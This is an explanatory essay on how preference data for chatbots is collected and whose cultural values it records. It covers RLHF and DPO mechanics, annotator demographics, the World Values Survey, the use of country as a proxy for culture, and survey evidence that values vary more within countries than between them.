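# Who speaks for a culture in preference data collection

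## What is preference data, and how does a culture get into it?

Preference data record which of a language model's answers a person chose or rated higher. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text, and with that training alone it may continue a question instead of answering it. Companies that build chatbots therefore train the model further on evidence of which answers people like. They recruit people, usually for pay, to read several answers to the same message and pick one. Researchers call these people annotators and the answers candidate responses.

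People disagree about what a good answer is, and some of that disagreement correlates with religion, country and upbringing. Researchers have responded by collecting preference data in many countries and describing the results as multicultural. Survey statistics and political philosophy each help answer whether such a dataset records the preferences of a culture or only those of the people who happened to sign up.

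### From one choice to a trained model

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Meta's Community Alignment dataset, gives an example in which a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One candidate response expresses hope that the user's faith will bring strength. Another offers a reminder that healing takes time, without mentioning religion. An annotator picks one. *Constitutional AI* (Anthropic, 2022) describes the resulting record as a prompt, a pair of responses and a crowdworker's label. The reason for the choice is usually missing. Someone who picked the secular answer may be an unbeliever, or may be devout and find it presumptuous to bring up a stranger's faith.

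The older way to train on such records is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

1. Annotators write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. Annotators rank between four and nine candidate responses to each prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns from the rankings to give any answer a score.
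3. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model converts the difference between two answers' scores into a probability. If the chosen answer scores r₁ and the rejected one r₂, the predicted probability of that choice is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), and training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Suppose 100 annotators see the two answers about grief and 70 pick the secular one. The best-fitting gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85. The 30 choices of the religious answer only make this gap smaller, because the score depends on the prompt and the answer, not on who was choosing.

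The third step can turn a majority among annotators into near-unanimity in the model's answers. Training maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the model from the first step. At the mathematical optimum, the odds of the secular answer over the religious one grow by a factor of e^(gap/β). Ouyang and colleagues set β at 0.02, which with a gap of 0.85 gives a factor of more than a billion billion. Real training stops far short of that optimum but shifts the odds in the same direction, so when 70 annotators out of 100 prefer the secular answer, the model can end up giving it nearly every time.

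A newer method, introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the choices. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model as a reference. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, likens this to ordinary supervised learning and notes that training a reliable reward model is hard. The two methods differ little in whose choices count, because both start from the same records and in theory share the same optimum.

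Preference data also reflects the outlook of people other than the annotators. Ouyang and colleagues name the researchers who wrote the instructions and ruled on hard cases, and the customers whose prompts the annotators worked through. The candidate responses also limit which preferences annotators can express. When Zhang and colleagues drew four responses from a model in the ordinary way, the set included an answer expressing traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged across models. If both answers to a question about grief are secular, a devout annotator can only choose the better secular one.

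### The first annotators

The datasets that established these methods came from very few people. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, which researchers still use widely. Workers chatted with a model and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. In a separate task, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful response. The researchers largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

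Those workers came mostly from the US-based part of Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The team had tried international workers and judged their data considerably worse, based on spot-checks rather than a systematic study.

Zhang and colleagues report that there were 115 annotators and that 28 of them produced most of the data. But in the original paper, Bai and colleagues describe surveying the demographics of 115 "general" workers, who mainly tried to provoke the model, and a separate group of 28 "select" workers, who regularly received the high-priority tasks. They also mention that roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data when the team was choosing whom to keep. By either account, a few dozen people produced most of the data. Of the 28 select workers, 19 were white, 20 had a college degree or more, and none was over 54.

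InstructGPT relied on about 40 contractors. Ouyang and colleagues screened applicants partly on how often their rankings matched the researchers' own, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. Only 19 contractors answered the demographic survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, so most were not Western by nationality. About three-quarters of respondents were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. The data the contractors worked on was at least 96% English. Ouyang and colleagues state that the procedure aligns the model to the preferences of a specific group and not to any broader notion of human values.

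### A yardstick: the World Values Survey

To say that a model leans towards one culture, researchers need a measure of what people in different cultures value. Most of them use the World Values Survey, a long-running programme of national surveys on religion, family, politics and social trust. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart started it in 1981 as an extension of the European Values Study, according to *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025), and it has since covered more than 120 societies. The merged data from the two programmes are called the Integrated Values Survey. The latest wave available to *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) ran from 2017 to 2022, so the survey data are a few years older than the models.

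Inglehart and his colleague Christian Welzel reduced the survey to two axes, the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values. *Exploring the Unknown* (2011) describes traditional societies as stressing religion, deference to authority, national pride and ties between parents and children, and rejecting divorce, abortion, euthanasia and suicide. Secular-rational societies show the opposite pattern. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first.

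Both scores come from just ten indicators, which *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists as happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, the acceptability of homosexuality and of abortion, national pride, an index of post-materialism (roughly, ranking free speech and a say in government above order and stable prices) and an index of personal autonomy. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, finds which answers tend to go together and gives each respondent two scores. A country's place on the map is the weighted average of its respondents' scores.

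The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) reports that successive waves of the survey have reproduced both of the map's dimensions, with countries' positions relative to one another staying very stable. It also describes the general drift towards secular and self-expression values as "emancipatory moral progression". Plenty of people at the traditional end would dispute that description, which matters when a study places a chatbot in the secular, self-expressive corner.

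### The lean, and data as a remedy

Current models' answers fall in that corner. Zhang and colleagues gave 21 models a set of everyday prompts and had an automatic judge place the answers on the two dimensions. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of the scores of the people they surveyed fell within that range. The models' lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved the other way.

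*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 models with the expectations of 1,125 Americans and found that the models mentioned religion less often than people expected, especially on practical troubles such as bereavement, marriage and addiction. Its test uses the 150 questions, out of 343, with the widest mismatch, so it is better evidence of where the gap lies than of its average size.

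Building a model outside the West does not remove the lean toward Western values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that US values persist in Chinese models. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tested one American, one Polish and one Chinese model against survey answers from the three countries, and the worst fit was between the Chinese model and Chinese respondents. They attribute the general Western lean partly to annotators from Western, educated, rich societies. Filipinos and Bangladeshis outnumbered Americans in the InstructGPT survey, which fits that explanation poorly, but 19 replies are weak evidence. Another likely cause is the mostly English text that models are first trained on.

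One proposed remedy is more culturally varied training data. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) labelled 5.6 million samples and found cultural content in 65% of a multilingual web collection used for early training, 18% of a popular preference dataset and under 1% of a dataset for teaching reasoning. They conclude that developers cannot align a model to what is missing from its data. The percentages are rough because the human checkers often disagreed about what counted as cultural, but the drop is far too large to be explained by that disagreement.

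Datasets that claim cultural breadth now come in several kinds:

- Preferences from live conversations. For PRISM, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people born in 75 countries talk to models on topics of their own choosing and score the replies.
- Preferences on shared prompts. Community Alignment holds 233,319 comparisons from five countries, and at least ten people judged each of some 2,500 prompts, which makes disagreement visible.
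- Training examples made from survey answers. Czolgowski and Iyasele built fewer than 1,200 of these from the World Values Survey. They reduced the Polish model's misfit by 17%, but its worst-served groups changed from elderly Americans to elderly Chinese.
- Prompts and answers written by speakers of many languages, such as the Aya Dataset.
- Collections of customs, norms and local facts, such as CultureBank, NormAd and BLEnD.

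Only the first two kinds are preference data in the strict sense. A model can learn from the last kind that a custom exists without learning whether anyone wants a chatbot to bring it up.

### Who could have been asked

Judging a claim that a dataset is broad requires some terms from survey statistics. Suppose a developer has several answers to a question about grief and wants to know which one people in India prefer. The target population is everyone the dataset is meant to describe, here all adults living in India. The sampling frame is everyone the developer could actually have selected, such as people in households on an address list or account holders on an annotation platform.

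A probability sample selects people at random, and every person in the frame has a known chance above zero of being selected. A survey team might draw districts at random, then households, then one adult in each household. An adult who lives with four other adults has a fifth of the chance of one who lives alone, so the team counts that person's answer five times as heavily. Because the chances are known, the team can also estimate how far the result is likely to differ from the true value for the whole frame.

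In an opt-in panel, people sign themselves up for paid tasks or surveys, so nobody knows what chance any given adult had of ending up on the list. Researchers often draw a quota sample from the panel, recruiting until groups such as women or people over 60 reach their share of the population. Even when the proportions look right, researchers still have to assume that the women over 60 who joined the panel would answer like those who never heard of it, which is a strong assumption for a question about faith and mourning.

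Matching also cannot add people whom the sampling frame excludes. For their survey, Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov recruit 3,000 people in India and match them to the national population on age, gender, education and region. Participants read the prompts in Hindi or English, so an adult who reads only Tamil could not take part despite belonging to the target population. The team calls the matched parts of Community Alignment "balanced" rather than "representative" because the matching there covered only age, gender and ethnicity.

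A dataset named after a culture depends on three separate choices, and its makers can get one right and the others wrong. They choose which group to name, such as India, Hindi speakers or Hindus. They choose whom to recruit from that group and which sampling frame to use. They also choose what to ask, including which answers to compare on a topic such as grief, and whether annotators should pick the answer they would want for themselves or the one most people around them would want.

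## Why do these datasets let a country stand for a culture?

The makers of a cultural dataset have to name the group it describes, and most name a country or a language. The country proxy, which treats a person's country as their culture, is common enough that several literature reviews have counted its uses.

Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, surveyed 90 papers published between 2020 and 2024 and found that 37 used geographical region to mark out a culture, 35 used language and 17 used both. It is unclear whether the first two figures include the 17, so either 55 or 89 papers used at least one of these proxies, a majority in either case. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, read 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 and found that 36% used nationality. About 37% of the papers acknowledged that their proxy was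 too narrow or too coarse, and 28% said specifically that it missed variation within the group.

*CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent count, labelled 378 papers by their main proxy for culture. It found language in 72.8%, a country or region in 22.2% and something else in 5%. The papers come from the main archive of computational linguistics and include work on translation and dialect, where language is the obvious unit, so the count does not show that researchers have given up on countries.

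Work on whose preferences a model should follow shows a different pattern. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviewed attempts to make models reflect disagreement among people instead of a single preferred answer. It recorded whose judgments each study used to define success, counting a study more than once if it tested several groups. Of 38 entries, 17 used countries or regions, 14 used subgroups such as age or religious groups, and 7 used a whole population without dividing it. The difference between 17 and 14 means little because only one person coded each paper. According to *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026), a review of 105 tests of cultural alignment found a similar tilt, with the tests concentrated on majority populations, dominant languages and national categories (Wu, Chin and colleagues, *Incorporating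 Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment*, 2025).

Cultures labeled by language can also be defined by country. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) introduces a test with ten "cultures" named after languages. Its Arabic culture consists of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan, and its Spanish culture consists of Spain and Mexico. The paper justifies the list by citing the groupings in large cross-national surveys, which collect data country by country.

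### What makes a country convenient

Those surveys are probably the biggest reason these datasets let a country stand for a culture. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025), for example, takes the Integrated Values Survey as its "ground truth". The survey's samples from 92 countries are nationally representative for gender, age, education and religion. For each question, the paper calculates the weighted share of a country's respondents who agree, and it treats the list of those shares as the culture's values. A researcher could make the same calculation for Tamil speakers, but only from however many the Indian sample happened to include.

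Annotation platforms also make it easier to use country as a stand-in for culture. A platform that pays people generally knows which country they live in, so a researcher can filter by country without writing a new question. The researcher may need to write one to learn a person's caste, sect or home region.

Laws and products follow national borders too. A company that releases a chatbot in a country must comply with that country's regulations and get its currency and public holidays right. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) strongly criticize using country as a proxy for culture in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, but they accept that the nation can remain a useful category for regulatory needs and some comparisons, as long as researchers treat it as one layer among several.

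Another reason is convention. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) uses a survey that asked people, in an open-ended question, what they considered most important about "your culture", and let them decide which culture that was. The paper then groups the replies into nine countries, explaining that grouping by country has been the norm in the field. A respondent in India who wrote about Sikh or Bengali customs would count towards the Indian result.

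Adilazuarda and colleagues partly defend the convention of letting a country stand for a culture. They write that comparing a model's performance on "Western" and other countries is sociologically problematic, since the West has as many different cultural groups as anywhere else, but that the comparison can still show that models know little about life outside the West. That seems right when the gap is wide enough for a crude measure to detect. The defence is weaker for preference data, because the developer then trains a model on data labelled "Indian" and provides that model to Indian users.

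### What the proxy leaves out

None of the 90 papers in that survey explicitly defined culture. Some offered a phrase such as the way of life that distinguishes one group from another, but most left the definition implicit in their datasets. Adilazuarda and colleagues distinguish two kinds of proxy for culture. Demographic proxies, such as region, religion or age, define who belongs to it, and semantic proxies, such as food, kinship or values, define which part of life is studied. Every study uses both, explicitly or not. In preference data, the demographic proxy is usually the annotator's country, and the semantic proxy is the topics of the prompts.

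Anthropologists have argued about the concept of culture for more than a century, and AlKhamissi and colleagues trace the main steps. In 1911, Franz Boas rejected lists of traits and held that a culture has to be understood through its own history. In 1973, Clifford Geertz described culture as "webs of significance" that people spin, and asked for "thick description", an account of what people do together with what it means to them. A thin description reports only that people of a certain type behave in a certain way. By this standard, preference records are very thin because they usually record a choice without the reason for it.

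In 1959 Erving Goffman added the idea that people perform culture in front of others. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman build on the version of this idea in sociocultural linguistics, a group of related approaches to language and identity. In this version, people make and remake culture as they interact. Their example comes from an ethnography of Latina students in an American high school. One girl challenges another in Spanish, and the second, a member of a rival gang, answers in English that the first girl's Spanish isn't good enough to use on her. The first girl was using Spanish to assert that she was Mexican, and the second disputed her claim. By arguing over this, both girls confirmed that Spanish matters to being Mexican. A form with a box for nationality would record none of this and might well list both girls as American.

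This picture raises several problems for using country as a proxy for culture. One person belongs to several cultures, through religion, work, class or politics, and draws on different ones in different situations. Members of a group also disagree about its norms, and that disagreement is part of the culture, which is why AlKhamissi and colleagues object to datasets that treat the majority vote as the right answer. Norms change too, while a finished dataset stays the same. Finally, borders come from politics, colonial history and migration, and states drew few of them around people who already shared a way of life.

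AlKhamissi and colleagues looked at about 20 well-known benchmarks and marked six for using the nation-state as a proxy for culture. SeaExam and CulturalAtlas, for example, assign norms by country in statements that begin "In Chinese culture". SeaExam also puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, and LLM-GLOBE treats Arabic as equivalent to Middle Eastern culture. The team chose the benchmarks by hand to illustrate types of problem, so six out of 20 is not an estimate of how common this one is. The count may also be too low, because they did not mark NormAd, which they describe as testing everyday etiquette in 75 countries.

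Another objection is that averaging the answers of a group's members does not reveal the group's culture. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) argues that studies comparing a model's answers with survey results are flawed tests of cultural alignment, whatever their results. If that is correct, a better national sample would not help, because it would still measure the wrong thing. But the argument is weaker against preference data, which is meant to record what people choose. A developer who makes no claim about culture may still want to know which answer most adults in India would prefer.

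Using the country average also creates a problem that doesn't depend on any theory of culture. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate it with an invented population made up of two groups of equal size. In the first group, 80% of people prefer answer A, and in the second, 20% do. The overall share is (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.5. A model that reverses the groups, predicting 20% for the first and 80% for the second, also gets an overall share of 0.5. It matches the country average exactly but is wrong by 60 percentage points about both groups. If the groups were devout and secular people and the question were how to answer someone in mourning, the model would still get a perfect score on a country-level test. How closely real countries resemble this example depends on how much values vary within them, which surveys can measure.

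The theoretical objection is hard to put into practice, because a developer needs a list of people to recruit and a theory in which identities emerge from conversation does not supply one. Zhou and colleagues suggest finding cultural categories in the data instead of fixing them beforehand, but admit that current methods fall well short of the theory. The critique is therefore more useful for limiting what developers claim about a dataset than for deciding whom to recruit. A dataset described as the choices of people living in India can be accurate and useful, but calling it a record of Indian culture requires a further argument, which few makers of such datasets attempt.

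### Localization as a humbler aim

Zhou and colleagues argue that much of the work aimed at "cultural competence" would make more sense if described as localization, the long-established practice of adapting software to the places where people use it. That description would make the claims more modest. Companies were translating menus and changing date formats long before machine translation was any good, and nobody took this to mean that the software understood a culture.

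Localization forces a developer to be specific in ways that talk of culture does not. The developer has to say what the application is for, which limits how much local knowledge it needs. The developer also has to list the application's audiences. A website that offers its interface in "Spanish" has picked one variety of Spanish over others, and Zhou and colleagues think it better to make such choices openly. Finally, the developer has to decide how the system should behave towards its users. A recipe app might do well to suggest local substitutes for an ingredient, but a health service that adjusts its advice to a patient's presumed culture may stereotype them.

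When a system is built for a specific audience, the country may no longer be the natural unit. Zhou and colleagues suggest that differences in medical literacy could matter more than nationality for a health chatbot. One of their examples of a localized system is a shopping agent that avoids buying food forbidden by a user's religion, and religious dietary laws apply across countries.

The proposal suits collections of local facts and etiquette better than it suits preference data. A developer can check whether a model shows the right banknotes. Preferences are harder to settle. A company localizing a chatbot for India, for example, might have to decide whether the chatbot should mention faith to a grieving user. Calling the task localization makes the company say who its users are, but it still has to find out what those users want, and they will disagree.

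### Who counts as being from a country

A developer who accepts the country as the unit still has to decide who is from it. "From India" can mean birth, residence, citizenship, ancestry, first language, years spent there or simply what a person says when asked. These criteria select different people. The table applies five of them to four imaginary candidates.

| Candidate | Born in India | Lives in India | Indian citizen | Indian parents | In India for 5 of the past 15 years |
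|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 40, born in Mumbai to Indian parents, moved to London at three, now solely a British citizen | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Nepali citizen, born in Kathmandu to Nepali parents, has lived in Delhi for ten years | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Indian citizen, born and raised in Chennai by Indian parents, has studied in Toronto for two years | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
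| British citizen, born and raised in Birmingham by Indian parents | No | No | No | Yes | No |

No two columns select the same people. First language would also divide them, because a dataset that requires Hindi would exclude the student from Chennai if she grew up speaking Tamil. Self-identification could include the woman from Birmingham, who meets only one of the five criteria, and exclude the man from Mumbai, who may only ever have thought of himself as a Londoner.

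Published datasets differ in how they assign people to countries, and they don't always make this clear. PRISM counts countries by birth, whereas the Indian survey behind Community Alignment recruited people living in India. A nurse born in Kerala who lives in Manchester could add to India's total in PRISM but would not have qualified for the Community Alignment survey. Some projects give readers too little information to judge. AlKhamissi and colleagues complain that LLM-GLOBE rarely reports who its annotators were.

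### Annotators who live abroad

Many annotation platforms have most of their workers in a few rich countries, so recruiting people who have left the country under study is tempting. Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) are unusually open about doing this in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* They tested whether GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, could recognise the social norms in stories from China, India, Iran and the United States. They took 20 film plots per country from English Wikipedia and had 88 annotators write short rules that the plots brought to mind, in the form "it is immoral to...". Another 56 annotators rated these rules and GPT-4's for accuracy, stereotyping and how specific they were to the culture.

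The team recruited partly by word of mouth and partly through a platform called CloudConnect, whose workers live in English-speaking countries. Annotators had to have lived in the relevant country for at least five of the past 15 years, a rule modelled on earlier work by Bhatia and colleagues. The rule is sensible but lets in a wide range of people. A 25-year-old who left Iran at 15 qualifies based only on childhood years there. So does a foreigner who spent five years in Shanghai for work, unless another question screens them out. The rule also excludes someone who lived in Tehran until the age of 50 and left 16 years ago.

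Liu and colleagues regarded these annotators as bicultural and tried to get them thinking about the relevant culture. Before starting, each annotator looked at five pictures of things such as flags, historical sites and festivals, and answered questions about them. Psychologists call this cultural priming, and experiments have found that it can shift how bicultural people respond. But it may also shift them towards a stereotyped view of a country. That matters when interpreting one of the study's main results, that people's rules were more specific to their culture than GPT-4's. The difference was modest, and only the annotators had been shown national symbols first.

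Annotators who live abroad may choose differently from people at home for other reasons. Emigrants differ from those who stay even before they leave, often in education and command of English. Once abroad, they may adopt some of their neighbours' values, or they may keep norms that people at home have since dropped. Distance can also make them notice customs that nobody at home would think to mention. This helps when the task is to describe a norm, but it may distort the answer when the task is to state a preference.

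The size of these effects is hard to judge from this study because it compared its annotators with GPT-4, not with people still living in China, India or Iran. A small comparison group of residents, given the same plots and no pictures of flags, would have helped separate the effects of emigration and priming. Builders of preference datasets can easily run an equivalent check by recording country of birth, country of residence and years spent in each as separate fields, then testing whether emigrants and residents choose the same answers.

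## Do values differ more within countries than between them?

Values differ more within countries than between them on almost everything that large surveys measure, usually by a wide margin. Estimates of the share of variation that country accounts for range from about 1% to more than 30%, depending on the topic, who answers and how well the questions work.

These figures are estimates of the between-country share, or intraclass correlation. To calculate it for one question, a researcher takes the variance of all the answers, which is their average squared distance from the overall mean, and splits it into two parts. Between-country variance comes from the gaps between each country's mean and the overall mean. Within-country variance comes from the gaps between people and the mean of their own country. The formula is:

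between-country share = between-country variance / (between-country variance + within-country variance)

The share of variance between countries is 0 when every country has the same mean, and 1 when everyone within a country gives the same answer but countries differ. In Wu and Bodhwani's invented population, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other preferred answer A, the variance between the groups is 0.3² = 0.09 and the total is 0.25, so the share is 0.36. Surveys typically find smaller gaps between countries, even on religion and sexuality.

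### What the surveys find

Research on work values gives the lowest estimates of how much values differ between countries. Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist, surveyed employees of the computer company IBM, and his 1980 book made it common to score countries on a few cultural dimensions. He acknowledged that country accounted for only 4.2% of the variance in the answers. Gerhart and Fang reanalysed his data in 2005 and got 1–7% for the questions behind his dimensions. These figures could be too low or too high. Surveying a single company probably hides some real differences between countries, but leaving out farmers, pensioners and the unemployed also makes each country look more uniform than it is.

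Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, quote both figures but estimate a much higher between-country share. They pooled 558 studies that measured Hofstede's four original dimensions: acceptance of unequal power, individualism, competitiveness as opposed to care for others, and discomfort with uncertainty. Depending on the dimension, 16–21% of the variance was between countries and about 80% was within them. An earlier analysis by two of the same researchers had put the between-country share at 10–30%.

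Each data point in the analysis is the average of a whole sample, so the 80% does not measure differences between individuals. Averaging removes most of the differences between people, and much of the remaining variation within a country is between samples, such as one of students and one of managers. The same calculation on individual answers would probably attribute less of the variation to country. However, the team merged some countries into regions for lack of data, which makes the reported share for country smaller than it would otherwise be, because any difference between Sweden and Norway counts as variation within Scandinavia.

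In 2011, Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz used three datasets, covering 67, 19 and 62 countries, to avoid relying on one questionnaire. They also concluded that values vary much more within countries than between them. Country mattered more for religion, accounting for about a quarter of the variation in how much people valued being devout.

The latest wave of the World Values Survey allows a comparison across many more topics. Its main version holds answers to 243 questions from 87,882 people in 59 countries. Averaging the between-country shares of questions on the same topic gives these figures:

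| Topic | Average between-country share |
|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% |
| Religion | 26% |
| Migration | 17% |
| Corruption | 17% |
| Economy | 13% |
| Science and technology | 9% |

Twenty English-speaking graduates sorted the questions into these topics. Under the survey's own headings, the figure for economic values falls below 10%. A larger version of the data adds the European Values Study and covers 147,260 people in 88 countries, but the two programmes share only 139 questions. Results from the two versions correlate at 0.60, so the results depend partly on how many Western countries are in the sample.

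Topics that sound alike can differ greatly in how much answers vary by country. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that most people everywhere call friends and family important, so country explains very little of the variation in that answer. Countries differ sharply, however, on the importance of religion. Even views on sexuality vary more within countries than between them.

Saucier, Kenner and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-cultural differences in a global “survey of world views”*, found a similar pattern in a very different sample. They gave items from nearly 50 psychological measures to 8,883 people, almost all of them students, in 33 countries. Countries differed most on religion, family roles and living arrangements, and ethnic nationalism, and less on the values that cross-cultural psychologists usually study. Hofstede's figure may therefore be low partly because he studied attitudes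 to work, and countries differ more on other subjects.

For preference data, the variation between topics matters more than any overall average. A developer collecting choices about how a chatbot should discuss homosexuality has good reason to expect the results to differ by country, but much less reason to expect this for choices about how to explain a vaccine or a tax.

### Noise and habits of answering

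Some of the variation within countries is measurement error rather than disagreement. People misread questions, tick the wrong box or would answer differently on another day. When such errors are random, they largely cancel out in a country's mean but still add to the variance among individual answers, which lowers the share of variance that lies between countries.

Suppose 15% of the variance in answers to a question is between countries and 85% is within them. If half of the within-country variance is noise, differences between countries account for 15 / (15 + 42.5), or 26%, of the variance in people's real opinions. The same correction would raise Hofstede's 4.2% only to about 8%, so the national effect he found would still be small. Taras and colleagues did not correct for unreliable measures because most of the 558 studies they used had not reported the necessary figures.

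Answering habits can push the share up instead. Some people tend to agree with any statement they read (acquiescence), and some prefer the ends of a scale to the middle. If such a habit is more common in one country than in another, it can shift the country's average. Suppose two equally large countries have identical values, but people in one mark their answers 0.3 points higher on a five-point scale. If the standard deviation within each country is 1 point, the habit alone produces a between-country share of 0.15² / (1 + 0.15²), or about 2%. That is half of Hofstede's figure, but producing the 26% for religion would take a far larger difference in habits. Saucier and colleagues suggest that students may vary less in acquiescence than the general population, which is one advantage of an otherwise narrow sample.

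Translation raises a related problem, because comparing means only makes sense if a question measures the same thing in every country, a property called measurement invariance. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reviews the debate. Alemán and Woods warned in 2016 that the value scales of the World Values Survey lack this property outside advanced post-industrial democracies. Other researchers have found better comparability for a short values questionnaire in the European Social Survey. Developers therefore have less reason to treat Zimbabwe's position on the Inglehart–Welzel map as exact than Sweden's.

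Preference data avoid some of these difficulties. An annotator who chooses between two answers isn't asked to agree with a statement or pick a point on a scale. Datasets that ask people to score each answer, as PRISM does, are more exposed, because people in one country may tend to give higher scores than people in another. Random error affects both kinds of data. When two answers are similar, the choice between them may be nearly random, and a dataset full of such choices will make any country look divided.

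### What a small share looks like

An example with two countries of equal size shows what a share of 15% means. Suppose answers in each country follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the two means differ by d. Each mean lies d/2 from the overall mean, so the between-country variance is d²/4 and its share of the total is (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4). For a share of 0.15, d is 0.84.

With that gap, the two curves overlap by about 67%. A random person from the higher-scoring country outscores a random person from the other about 72% of the time. On a question about how much comfort people find in religion, for example, many people in the more devout country will find less comfort in it than the average person in the less devout one.

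The table below repeats the calculation for other shares. Its last two columns give the chance of correctly guessing which of the two countries a person comes from.

| Between-country share | Gap between means (standard deviations) | Overlap | Person from higher country scores higher | Correct guess from one answer | Correct guess from ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2% (Hofstede's survey) | 0.42 | 83% | 62% | 58% | 75% |
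| 15% (worked example) | 0.84 | 67% | 72% | 66% | 91% |
| 26% (religion) | 1.19 | 55% | 80% | 72% | 97% |
| 31% (sexuality) | 1.34 | 50% | 83% | 75% | 98% |

These figures describe a world with only two countries. In a survey of many countries where 15% of the variance is between countries, two countries picked at random would typically be about 0.6 standard deviations apart. Some pairs would be much further apart and others almost identical.

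The guesses improve quickly with more answers because small differences add up. Suppose ten items each separate the two countries by 0.84 standard deviations and are independent of one another within each country. Adding a person's ten answers together multiplies the gap between the countries by 10 but the spread within each country by only the square root of 10, about 3.2, so the gap grows to 2.66 standard deviations. Guessing a person's country from which side of the midpoint their total falls on will then be right about 91% of the time.

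*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), which builds synthetic preference data from the Integrated Values Survey, tested whether people's answers reveal where they live. The test used 100 respondents each from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, and their answers to 41 groups of questions, mostly about how people ought to behave or what goals are worth pursuing. A simple classifier picked the right country for 89.4% of the respondents left out of its training, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

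Unlike the answers in the worked example, real survey answers are not independent. Someone who considers God very important is also more likely to reject abortion, so the second answer adds little to the first. But the classifier had far more than ten answers to use, and the five countries are very different from one another. Agarwal and colleagues take its accuracy as a sign that values differ between the countries. They are probably right, but the accuracy may also reflect anything else that varied by country, including translation and habits of answering.

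The classifier can therefore score highly even if country explains only a small share of the variance in answers to each question. It uses many answers to predict a country, whereas a developer who trains a model on data labelled "Indian" has to use a country to predict which answer a particular user would prefer. If country explains 15% of the variance in answers to a question, knowing someone's country shrinks the typical error in predicting their answer by only about 8%.

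### A test on chatbot answers

Most of this evidence comes from questions about life in general, and the same values may not govern which chatbot answer a person prefers. Zhang and colleagues tested whether they do in the YouGov survey that accompanied Community Alignment. The full survey covered 15,000 adults, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

The researchers began with an exploratory study of about 200 people per country, who judged sample answers and wrote some of their own. The two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions separated people's preferences especially well, so about 70% of the 60 everyday prompts in the main survey used one of them. Each participant saw 20 prompts, each with four answers of two or three sentences. Two answers represented opposite ends of a value dimension, such as traditional and secular-rational, and a third was balanced between them.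 The fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3.

The team scored each secular-rational or self-expression choice 1, each balanced choice 0.5, and each traditional or survival choice 0, then averaged each person's scores. In all five countries, the averages centred on the balanced answer but spread widely, with many people in every quadrant of the map. The spread looked similar across countries, and the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions did not explain differences between the countries on these prompts.

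The dimensions exist to describe differences between countries. According to *Measuring the Machine*, they explain about 71% of the variance between societies in the World Values Survey. If differences between countries make up 15% of all the variation in an answer, then 71% of that is about 11% of the total. The dimensions therefore leave most differences between individuals unexplained, even in the survey they come from.

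Zhang and colleagues think the everyday, non-political prompts may explain the result. The dimensions come from questions on subjects such as God and abortion, whereas the YouGov prompts included "Who were the Normans?" and requests for productivity tips or a travel blog headline. A devout Brazilian and a secular one may both want a clear, useful answer to such prompts. The team selected candidate responses that differed in values, but participants could choose on tone or helpfulness instead. Participants also had not written the prompts, and they might apply other standards to their own questions. The team left a few prompts untranslated because they did not carry over to other cultures, such as one about the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and this may have removed a few more differences between countries.

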